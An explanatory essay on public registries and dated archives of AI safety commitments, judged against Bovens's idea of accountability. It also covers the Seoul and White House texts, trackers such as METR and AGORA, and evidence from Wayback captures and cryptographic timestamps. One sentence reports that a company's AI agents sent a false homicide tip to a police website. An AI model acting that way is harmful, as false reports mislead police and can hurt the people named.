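# Public registries and dated archives of AI safety commitments, and whether they create accountability

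## What a public commitment is and what accountability requires

An AI safety commitment is a public statement in which an AI company promises to do or not do something to limit the harm its systems could cause. Most are voluntary, meaning no statute required the company to make them. Since 2023, governments have gathered several commitments into joint texts signed by many companies, and individual companies have published more on their own. Governments, nonprofits and researchers record commitments in registries, which are maintained lists of each commitment's author, text and date, and in archives, which keep dated copies of documents so that earlier versions stay readable. These records help hold a company to its commitments only if someone can use them to make the company answer for its conduct, which requires much more than the records themselves.

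At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents on how each company would assess and limit severe risks from its models. They were due by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. About a month after that summit, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed seven signatories with no framework. xAI had published a draft, and IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices. Reasonable people could disagree about whether each of these companies had broken its promise. Three of the seven had signed only days before the Paris summit, so perhaps they deserved more time. A draft is a framework of a sort, and IBM had at least published something. The text the companies signed named nobody who could settle such disputes.

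### Promises, claims and forecasts

The Seoul undertaking was a promise, a statement about what a company will do later. A company breaks a promise by acting differently or, if there is a deadline, by missing it. Without a deadline, a company that has done nothing can always say that it will act later. A claim about present practice, such as a company's statement that it tests its models before release, is true or false on the day it is made. Evidence against the claim has to concern that day, and later good behaviour will not make it true. A forecast can turn out wrong without anybody having broken their word. One can fault the forecaster only for carelessness or for not having believed the forecast.

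A promise, a claim about present practice and a forecast all appeared within days of each other in the autumn of 2026, after six companies had signed a safety accord at the White House. In a story carried by the news site KSL, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was committed to embedding external assessors, which is a promise. Google pointed to a post in which its chief executive wrote that the company does appropriate testing, which is a claim about present practice that the word "appropriate" makes hard to refute. In a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said he expected the accord to give people more confidence in the technology, which is a forecast. Anyone who recorded all three as commitments would later credit Google with keeping a promise it had not made.

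Real texts blur these distinctions. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the earliest of the joint texts, the companies say they "intend" their commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. Read strictly, this describes only what the companies intended in July 2023. A company that abandoned its commitments two years later could truthfully say that it had intended to keep them and had since changed its mind.

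### From a text to a consequence

Companies and governments often use "accountability" to mean little more than openness or good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and defend its conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and judge its answers. The forum may be a person or a body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor may face consequences after the forum has judged its conduct.

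Theorists disagree about whether accountability requires possible consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only providing information, but he does not require that anyone actually impose them. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", since an ombudsman often has no power to punish but may still secure redress, and bad publicity can wreck a career without any formal penalty. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

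Voluntary commitments fit parts of this account, since Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, and he counts informal consequences. But he insists that the actor direct its explanation to a specific forum, and publishing it on a website falls short of that. He considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. He also has doubts about accountability to interest groups and the public at large, because the possibility of judgement and sanction is often missing. Bovens was writing about public bodies, and accountability is, if anything, harder to establish for companies, because a parliament has a standing claim on a government agency that it does not have on a firm that has only volunteered a promise.

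Under this definition, holding a company to a promise requires five things. The forum needs a fixed text to measure the company's conduct against. It needs a proven date, because it is judging past conduct and must know which wording was in force when the company acted. It needs evidence of what the company did. Somebody then has to reach a judgement, which on Bovens's account includes questioning the company and hearing its explanation. Finally, it must be possible for the company to face consequences. Bovens does not list the text or the date among his elements. He could more or less take them for granted, since public bodies usually work under statutes and mandates that somebody else wrote and dated, whereas a company that makes a voluntary promise writes its own standard and can rewrite it.

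Dated publication gives outsiders the text of a commitment, and also its date if they have some reason to trust it. The text matters because nobody can compare a company's conduct with a document they have never seen. For example, in August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public could not read US government rules for the most advanced models.

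Published material shows whether a developer kept a commitment only when the developer promised a document, as at Seoul, where anyone could check whether a framework had been published. For other commitments, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, and the public learned about their progress from the press. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) relays an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

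Publishing a commitment supplies neither the judgement nor the consequence. It may still have an indirect effect because, as Bovens observes, many actors anticipate a forum's negative judgement and adjust their policies beforehand. A company that knows its promise is on file could plausibly behave better before anyone complains, but only if it expects a forum to judge it and has reason to care about the judgement.

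### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first joint text on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) added Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI on 12 September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024.

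The signatories made eight commitments. They agreed to red-team their models, which means having insiders and outsiders attack them to find dangerous behaviour. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect the unreleased weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They would also develop ways for users to tell when sound or images are AI-generated, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. Finally, they would prioritise research on societal risks and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

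Public commitments vary greatly in how far anyone could check them. It is possible to check whether a report exists, but there is no clear test of whether a company has "prioritised" research enough. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no decidable criteria in the text, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies, which averaged 53 per cent.

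"The White House commitments" are two texts with the same eight headings, so it also matters which one a company signed. In the July 2023 text, the clauses on particular models covered only models more powerful overall than anything then released, with OpenAI's GPT-4 among the examples. Those clauses would not have applied to a new model that merely matched GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which is a much broader scope for a company behind the leaders. But this version also added qualifications. Companies would attend to the listed dangers in red-teaming "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and would share information in a manner consistent with their contractual obligations. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024),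 which announced Apple's signature, reproduces neither text.

The companies took on the commitments immediately and set no deadlines, and no one arranged for monitoring. The reporters O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion two years later. The nearest thing to supervision was a statement in the official fact sheet that the administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". The fact sheet survives as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents.

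A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The 2023 text includes a promise to publish such a report for each significant new model within scope. The report should include the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. In the chain from text to consequence, a system card is evidence of conduct, but the company writes it about itself, and it consists largely of claims about present practice.

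### The Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

Nine of the sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 had already signed commitments at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories on 7 February 2025, and the news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

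The Seoul text is more demanding than its predecessor and has a deadline. By the summit in France, each company was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks (AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. It would also explain how the company would keep its models below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies choose the thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments "as appropriate". They may change their approach later if they publish the change and their reasons.

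One of the three outcomes in the text is that organisations "are accountable" for developing and deploying their models safely. The single paragraph under this outcome commits companies to setting up internal governance frameworks and assigning roles, responsibilities and resources. This is not yet accountability on Bovens's definition, because the paragraph identifies no forum outside the company. Companies also promise public transparency about implementation, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agree to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their adherence, so a company could comply by stating that none of them do. When the UK government announced the agreement, it said that companies had committed to "accountable governance structures",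 but it had not made itself or anyone else responsible for monitoring compliance.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recounts that several companies began voluntarily publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, before Seoul. Legislators have since begun to regulate the frameworks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Each sets out how the developer will evaluate its models for severe risks and what security measures and safeguards it will apply in response. A framework is mostly a set of promises, and a model's system card is where a reader would look for the company's own account of whether it kept them. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework, while twenty had signed the Seoul text.

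### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier texts, did not sign this one. The 308-word accord is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

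Under the agreement, each company agrees to four steps. It will run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from breaking into other systems. It will assign an internal team to check that those controls work. It will have an independent external auditor or evaluator check the same thing. And it will designate an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems they identify. None of the steps has a date. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, and left standards to future meetings among themselves. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

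This improves on both earlier texts in one respect, because the board committee is a forum, or close to one, that receives evidence and is supposed to get problems fixed. But the company designates the committee, and none of the four steps requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press in a story KSL carried that the accord lacks the 2023 text's specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned in the same story that evaluators whom a company employs or hires are open to undue pressure. An outsider checking in 2027 whether a signatory had kept its word would have the accord's text and date, but would have to ask the company for any other evidence.

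The government has not clearly taken on the role of forum either. The White House did not directly answer the Associated Press's questions about how it would monitor implementation. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the force's work as coordinating federal policy and reporting within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI, which is different from supervising the six companies. Still, when Anthropic disclosed that month that its AI agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House responded that notification and remediation were "not optional". The four steps include remediation but not notifying the government or anyone else outside the company.

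## Who records AI safety commitments

Nobody keeps a complete register of AI safety commitments. To find out what a company promised, a researcher has to check government web pages, nonprofits' lists, a university archive and the company's own website. The organizations keeping these records have different purposes, and most record the text of a promise without tracking what the company did about it.

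### Governments and international bodies

The UK government published its page on the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the day it announced them. The page's update log has only two entries. The first records the original publication, and the second, dated 7 February 2025, records the addition of companies but does not list their names. The deadline for publishing a safety framework was 10 February 2025, and the log has no entry on which companies met it.

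The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes reports from AI developers on how they apply a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed on in 2023 through the Hiroshima process. The first reports appeared in April 2025. Developers answer a common questionnaire, which makes them easier to compare, but they write their own answers and the OECD does not grade them. Most of the content describes current practice, so the reports are better evidence of what companies claim to be doing than of what they have promised to do.

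The European Commission lists the companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers models that can serve many different purposes. A listed company may have signed only part of the code. xAI, for example, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list shows only who signed, though the code itself is fairly exact in places. METR quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

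### Nonprofits, universities and individuals

METR's list of safety frameworks is more useful for looking up a particular company, because it links to the documents. In 2025 the list showed when each framework was published and last updated, and it named the Seoul signatories that had published nothing. A newer version, METR's *Published company policies*, also keeps superseded texts. When Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was at version 3.4, readers could open eight earlier versions, going back to September 2023. But METR dates these versions only by month. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 are both dated April 2026, so a reader who wants to know which was in force on 15 April would have to look elsewhere.

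METR has an interest in the success of these frameworks, since it introduced the idea in 2023, drafts example frameworks and offers to help companies that are considering one. It states that listing a document is not an endorsement. Its interest probably matters little for a list of links, but would matter more if METR also graded the frameworks there.

AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive) stores the full text of its documents. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, created it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA* home page offers a collection of corporate policies and commitments alongside many collections of laws. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive held several hundred documents at its launch in mid-2024 and covered US federal law most thoroughly. It held about 1,000 by the time researchers used a language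 model to classify its contents for MIT's *AI Governance Map*.

AGORA mainly covers legislation, which limits its use for tracking promises. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* warns that documents are missing, that software drafts the summaries before a person reviews them, and that comparing successive versions of pending legislation is not a priority. Old copies do survive, because the team deposits numbered releases of the whole dataset in Zenodo, a public repository for research data. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), version 1.30.0, dates from 16 June 2026, and readers can still download version 1.22.0, Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2025), from November 2025. Each release comes with a hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. Someone who suspected that AGORA had replaced its copy of a commitment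 could compare the two releases.

Open Terms Archive checks most often. Its software has visited the policy pages of generative AI providers twice a day since 11 November 2025, so an outsider could date a change to within about half a day, compared with months for METR. The collection covers 56 documents from 12 services and runs on a server in Bremen, where a university laboratory reuses the data for its own archive of platform policies. However, the collection is meant to show how providers regulate the use of their products, so it suits terms of service and usage policies better than safety frameworks, which regulate the provider. The project invites volunteers to add documents, so the same method could perhaps cover frameworks too.

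The Midas Project, a small American watchdog, is unusual in trying to judge whether companies kept their commitments. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker assessed the sixteen original signatories against the February 2025 deadline and gave them letter grades. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the organisation's newsletter, Gallagher describes its broader Watchtower dashboard as tracking changes to the major companies' safety policies and violations of them. She links to its analyses of OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, the latest of which concern events in February 2026.

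AI Lab Watch, a website by Zach Stein-Perlman, has a page that collects companies' commitments. When he announced it in *AI companies' commitments*, he asked readers to send in any missing commitments that were relevant to AI safety and extreme risks "or otherwise notable". This is the broadest inclusion rule among these records. He kept the page separate from the site's scorecard, which rates companies on the actions he thinks they should take.

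That separation is sensible, because a company can have poor safety practices without breaking any promise, and a company that promised very little can easily keep its word. The best-known grading exercise is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside reviewers grade companies on their overall safety, so a bad grade does not show that a company broke a commitment.

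Companies also keep their own change logs and version numbers. METR found that all twelve frameworks published by December 2025 include provisions for updates. Each company decides what to log and how much to explain, so its log is most reliable for changes it was happy to announce.

| Record | Who runs and funds it | What gets in | How entries are dated | Do old versions survive? | Does it judge compliance? | Latest known update |
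|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul page | UK government | One joint text and its signatories | By day | Update log | No | 7 February 2025 |
| List of safety frameworks | METR, a nonprofit | Frameworks that companies have published | By month | Yes, for Anthropic's policy at least | Only by noting, in 2025, who had none | May 2026 or later |
| AGORA | Georgetown University research centre | Laws and policy documents, including some corporate commitments | By day, with the day of copying | In older releases of the dataset | No | 16 June 2026 |
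| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The Midas Project, a nonprofit that takes donations | The sixteen original Seoul signatories | Against the deadline of 10 February 2025 | Unclear | Yes, with letter grades | February 2025 |
| Watchtower | The Midas Project | Changes to major companies' safety policies, and violations | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Early 2026 or later |
| AI Lab Watch commitments page | One person, without funding | Any notable commitment | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
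| Generative AI collection | Open Terms Archive, which takes donations | 56 policy documents from 12 services | By twice-daily visits | Yes, from November 2025 | No | Continuous |
| Hiroshima process reports | OECD, funded by governments | Developers' answers to a questionnaire | By round of reporting | Unclear | No | April 2025 or later |
| Signatories to the EU code | European Commission | Signatures | Unclear | Unclear | No | August 2025 or later |
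| Change logs | Each company | Its own revisions | By the company | If the company keeps them | No | Varies |

### The Seoul promise in several records

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework appears in more of these records than any other commitment. The British page and AGORA both date it to 21 May 2024, and METR and the Midas Project work from the same promise. But the records differ on which companies made it. AGORA's copy, which dates from 22 September 2024, lists only the original sixteen, while METR also counts the four that joined later, including Nvidia.

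The British log does not name the companies added in February 2025, but comparing AGORA's outdated copy of the list with a later one can identify them. AGORA's copy has sixteen signatories and METR's list of December 2025 has twenty. The four additional companies are the same four that MLex had named.

AGORA's categories suit legislation, so they also fit the status of the Seoul commitments poorly. AGORA lists the text as "proposed" by a private-sector company and not yet enacted, with a warning that it has not been finalised, although two governments had announced it as an agreement already made. Nobody is going to enact the commitments, so the entry could stay marked as proposed indefinitely.

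The records disagree most sharply about which companies kept the promise. On 19 February 2025 the Midas Project announced that only six of the sixteen companies had fulfilled every component of the promise, in a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). A few weeks later METR listed ten of the same sixteen as having published a framework, a difference of four.

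| Company | AGORA copy, September 2024 | Midas Project, February 2025 | METR, early 2025 | METR, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signatory | Fell short | Framework published | Framework published |
| xAI | Signatory | Fell short | Draft published | Framework published |
| Mistral AI | Signatory | Fell short | No framework | No framework |
| Nvidia | Absent | Not covered | No framework | Framework published |

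The entries in Meta's row differ because METR and the Midas Project checked different things. METR's list records whether a document exists, while the Midas Project assessed whether the document contained everything the company had promised. Under the Seoul text, that includes risk thresholds, an explanation of how the company chose them, and specific examples of situations that would cross them. A company can publish something called a framework and still leave out part of this.

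METR's own research shows how difficult the second question is. Its December 2025 comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, but none in those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. These three companies did not necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk or by the setting in which they deploy a model. Someone has to read each framework and decide whether its contents amount to a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which also assessed twelve frameworks, concluded that their commitments are often too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them.

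xAI's February 2025 document consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and a fuller version followed in August, six months late. METR labeled the document a draft in its early list. By December it had correctly removed the label, because xAI had published a finished version. But a reader who saw only the December list would learn that xAI had a framework, not that it had missed the deadline. Because lists like METR's show the current state, checking whether a company was late requires an old copy of the list.

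The publisher of the British page announced the commitment and later added new signatories, but left it to others to find out whether the signatories kept it.

### Where the records are weak

Several of the records that do more than store texts depend on very few people. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman described his site as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". The founder of The Midas Project told potential funders that he was its only full-time employee and that it had begun with less than $25,000 and some volunteers. It has since had other staff, including a programme manager by early 2025. Its policy is to take no money from the companies it monitors or from their leaders, which protects its independence but rules out the richest potential donors in the field. Larger institutions such as Georgetown University have more people to share the work, but they mostly limit themselves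 to collecting documents. That may be because collecting a document takes little effort and offends nobody, whereas judging a company takes days of reading and risks a dispute with its lawyers.

Small projects are also easy to abandon. Stein-Perlman wrote when he launched his commitments page that he intended to keep it up to date, but this gave readers no more assurance than the companies' own stated intentions do. Institutions also let pages go stale, as the British page shows. METR's December 2025 comparison is generally careful and covers twelve frameworks, but one sentence still describes what "all three policies" contain, presumably left over from the first edition of August 2024. An outdated page does harm when readers think it is current. A registry could mostly avoid this by printing the date of its last check beside every entry. AGORA comes close by printing the date it collected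 each text.

The records also lack common identifiers, so nobody can link them automatically. Google signed the commitments at Seoul, but METR lists its framework under Google DeepMind. Some companies don't call theirs a framework. Magic has an "AGI Readiness Policy" and Nvidia has a "Frontier AI Risk Assessment". Anthropic's case is harder because it has two documents. Gallagher reports that besides its Responsible Scaling Policy, it published a separate, thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy a Californian law. METR's list tracks revisions of the Responsible Scaling Policy. A researcher who asked whether Anthropic had kept to "its framework" could get different answers depending on which document a record listed under that name. If every commitment and each of its versions had a permanent number, critics could cite the exact text and other people could find it.

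Many promises never become documents. OpenAI's autumn 2026 promise to embed external assessors, for example, reached the public through a spokesperson's remark to reporters. METR's list excludes such remarks because it includes only published frameworks. AGORA collects governance documents, and Open Terms Archive tracks a fixed set of web pages. Stein-Perlman's rule would include the remark, but one person would have to notice every interview, podcast and social media post by every executive. The records are therefore most likely to miss informal promises, which companies can most easily deny or reinterpret later.

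In other cases the party that made the promise also keeps the main record of it. This is true of change logs and, in substance, of the reports that the OECD publishes. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, partly entrenches this arrangement by requiring a large developer to publish its framework "on its internet website", where the company controls the official copy. Outside copies such as AGORA's therefore matter even when they are incomplete, because the company cannot change them.

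### Whether an official body can demand an explanation

No official body appears to combine a public registry of voluntary AI commitments with the role of a forum in Bovens's sense.

The UK government maintains the registry, but the Seoul text gives it no particular standing to ask why a company's framework is missing. Under the text, companies should share details they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments "or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, and none of the twenty signatories has its headquarters in Britain. South Korea, which announced the commitments jointly with Britain, is home to Naver and Samsung. The OECD is in a similar position to Britain, since it can publish developers' answers but cannot compel developers to give any.

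Private organisations can also send companies questions, but they can do little if a company chooses not to answer. The Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index included sixteen questions on whistleblowing policies and six on external testing before a model's release. Five of the nine companies completed it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four that did not respond as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Mistral and xAI had both signed the Seoul text, which commits them to public transparency about how they carry it out, but not to answering this questionnaire. The institute is also not a neutral questioner, since it has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

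Some officials do have real authority over a single company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it accepted conditions from state attorneys general, who retained oversight. The most important condition, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not its stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. An attorney general who doubted that the board had done so could ask for an explanation with some prospect of getting one. But these negotiated conditions do not cover what OpenAI promised at Seoul or at the White House.

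The European Commission comes closest to combining the two functions. It keeps the list of signatories to the code of practice, and the EU's AI Act lets it request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models and fine them. These powers apply whether or not a provider has signed the code. However, the Commission has no general power to enforce promises that signatories made elsewhere. For example, if a company breaks a Seoul commitment that matches no duty under the Act, the Commission has no special right to demand an explanation.

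## How a timestamp proves what was published and when

A timestamp can give a forum the proven date it needs. It is evidence that a particular text existed no later than a particular time. The weakest kind is a date printed on the company's own page, because the company controls the server and an employee can put any date above any text. They could publish a new page today with last March's date on it, or change a sentence on a page that really does date from March and leave the date alone. The second kind of backdating is harder to notice, because people who remember the page will find it where they expect it, with the date they expect.

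A printed date is still some evidence of when a page was published. Most are presumably honest, and a company that backdates a page risks being exposed by someone who saved the earlier version. But a reader who doubts the date cannot verify it from the page alone. Better evidence has to come from a source the company does not control.

### Copies held by a third party

The best-known source of such evidence is the Wayback Machine, a free service of the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. Its crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, have saved copies since 1996, and readers can submit pages too. The collection has passed a trillion pages, according to SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine*. Each copy, or capture, is marked with the time of the visit. If the archive holds a capture of a company's safety framework from 3 March and another from 10 March with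 a higher risk threshold, the company changed the threshold between those captures, even if the page gives a different date.

Captures are especially useful for catching unannounced edits. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that archived pages are often the only reliable record of how news stories first appeared, since publishers sometimes alter articles without telling readers. The same presumably holds for company policies. A capture also shows that the text was on the public web, which the cryptographic methods described below cannot do by themselves.

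However, the reader has to trust the archive's clock, software and security. The Internet Archive has no obvious motive to forge an AI company's framework, but outsiders have gotten into its systems. In October 2024 Doug Austin, who writes about electronic evidence, reported a breach that exposed 31 million accounts, though exposing accounts is different from altering captures.

Missing captures are a more common problem. William Slicker, a Florida lawyer, warns that the archiving is sporadic and sometimes catches only part of a site. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 had become inaccessible within a decade. By the Internet Archive's own analysis, the Wayback Machine has preserved only about 15 per cent of the pages that vanished. Crawlers probably visit a leading AI company's policies much more often than an average page, but they could still miss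 a version that was online for only two days. A crawler may also save a dynamic page's layout without its text, because the text is assembled in the reader's browser. Publishing a framework as a PDF mostly avoids this problem.

Website owners can also keep the crawler out. Lozo (2026) cites a Wired count of 241 sites that deny it access, including 23 news organisations. By May 2026 the Nieman Journalism Lab at Harvard had counted more than 340 American news sites that limited the archive, and SAN reports that USA Today's owner controls 80 per cent of them. The Guardian lets the crawler in but filters its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), so copies may exist that ordinary readers cannot find. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive to train models,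 but a reporter who interviewed them said none could point to direct evidence of this.

The sites named in these reports are news publishers and Reddit, not AI developers. The blocking still matters for AI commitments because news stories are often the only record of informal promises. An AI company could also block the crawler from its own policy pages. That would not break its Seoul promise to publish a framework, but outsiders would find it much harder to show what an earlier version contained.

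The Internet Archive apologised in *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) because its protections against automated traffic sometimes lock out real readers. In August 2026, the Internet Archive (2026) also asked New York's governor to veto a bill that would make operators of crawlers on news sites disclose their identity and purpose, because the sites could use that information to block archivists.

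### Wayback captures in American courts

Courts have had to decide how far to trust these copies. The leading discussion is Judge Higginbotham's (2022) opinion for the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring*. A company had bid $177,500 for a large housing module at an online auction and then refused to pay. It argued that the auction's terms limited its liability to 20 per cent of the bid, or $35,500. The auction page was no longer on the auctioneer's website, so the company relied on a Wayback capture of the terms and a printout that one of the auctioneer's employees had found on another firm's website. The trial judge accepted both, and the appeals court reversed.

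The trial judge had taken judicial notice of the capture, which means accepting its contents as fact without further proof. Federal Rule of Evidence 201 allows this for a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned", and the appeals court held that a private internet archive does not meet that standard. Without judicial notice, a party has to authenticate the capture under Rule 901 by producing enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. Rule 902 exempts certain documents, which it treats as self-authenticating. The Second, Third and Seventh Circuits had let courts rely on captures when a witness with personal knowledge vouched for the archive's reliability. Higginbotham inferred from this that captures are not self-authenticating.

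Other courts have been more willing to take judicial notice. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, allowed judicial notice to establish that a document was publicly accessible on the archive date, once other evidence had authenticated the document. Some trial courts have taken judicial notice, and others have refused.

In practice, the missing witness is not hard to supply. The Internet Archive sells affidavits that authenticate its records, but prefers that lawyers seek judicial notice or get the other side to agree that the records are genuine. LexisNexis (2019) put the price at $250 per request plus $20 or $30 for each page, with another $100 for notarisation, so authenticating a single page cost at most $380. In *Marten Transport LTD v Plattform Advertising Inc* (2016), a federal court in Kansas accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient under Rule 901. An article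 from the State Bar of Michigan suggests asking the opposing party to admit that the capture is accurate, or questioning under oath whoever maintains the website. Both would suit a lawsuit against an AI company over its own page, because the company should know what the page contained.

### Hashes and signed timestamps

Cryptographic methods can date a text without requiring a public copy. They start from a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing "will" to "may" in a fifty-page framework produces a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Two files with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than hashes, but cryptographers believe nobody can find such a pair. It is also infeasible to recover the framework from its hash. A company could therefore give a stranger the hash of a confidential document and show years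 later that the document had not changed.

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out a standard way to date a hash. It relies on a timestamping authority, an organisation that runs an accurate clock and guards a secret signing key. The applicant computes the file's hash and sends only that. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with its key, and returns it as a token. Later, anyone who has the file and the token can compute the hash again, compare it with the one in the token, and check the signature against the authority's public certificate. Any change to the file, even one comma, makes the comparison fail. *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (Pinkas, Pope and Ross, 2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better for the recorded time.

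Under the standard, the timestamping authority checks the type and length of the hash but never sees the document, and it must leave the applicant's identity out of the token. This protects confidential drafts, but it also means that the token is not evidence that the file was a safety framework, that a particular company wrote it, or that anyone published it.

The reader has to trust the authority to give the right time. As Comandini (2018) notes, a third party that attaches dates may attach a wrong one, and a thief who stole the authority's key could produce backdated tokens. Once the key is compromised, readers can no longer rely on any token signed with it, although a log of all the tokens may help separate genuine ones from forgeries. Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would have to corrupt both. Keys also have a limited life, so the holder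 of a token should have it stamped again from time to time, and a registry meant to last for decades would need someone to remember to do this.

OpenTimestamps, a free service created by the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, does not use a timestamping authority. It combines hashes from many users into one hash and puts it in a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin groups transactions into blocks, each with an approximate time in its header, and many computers keep copies of the chain of blocks. Changing a transaction would change its block's header, and anyone with a copy could see the mismatch. Todd estimates that the time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day. This is much less precise than the time in a signed token, but precise enough for most arguments about AI commitments, because versions are usually weeks or months apart.

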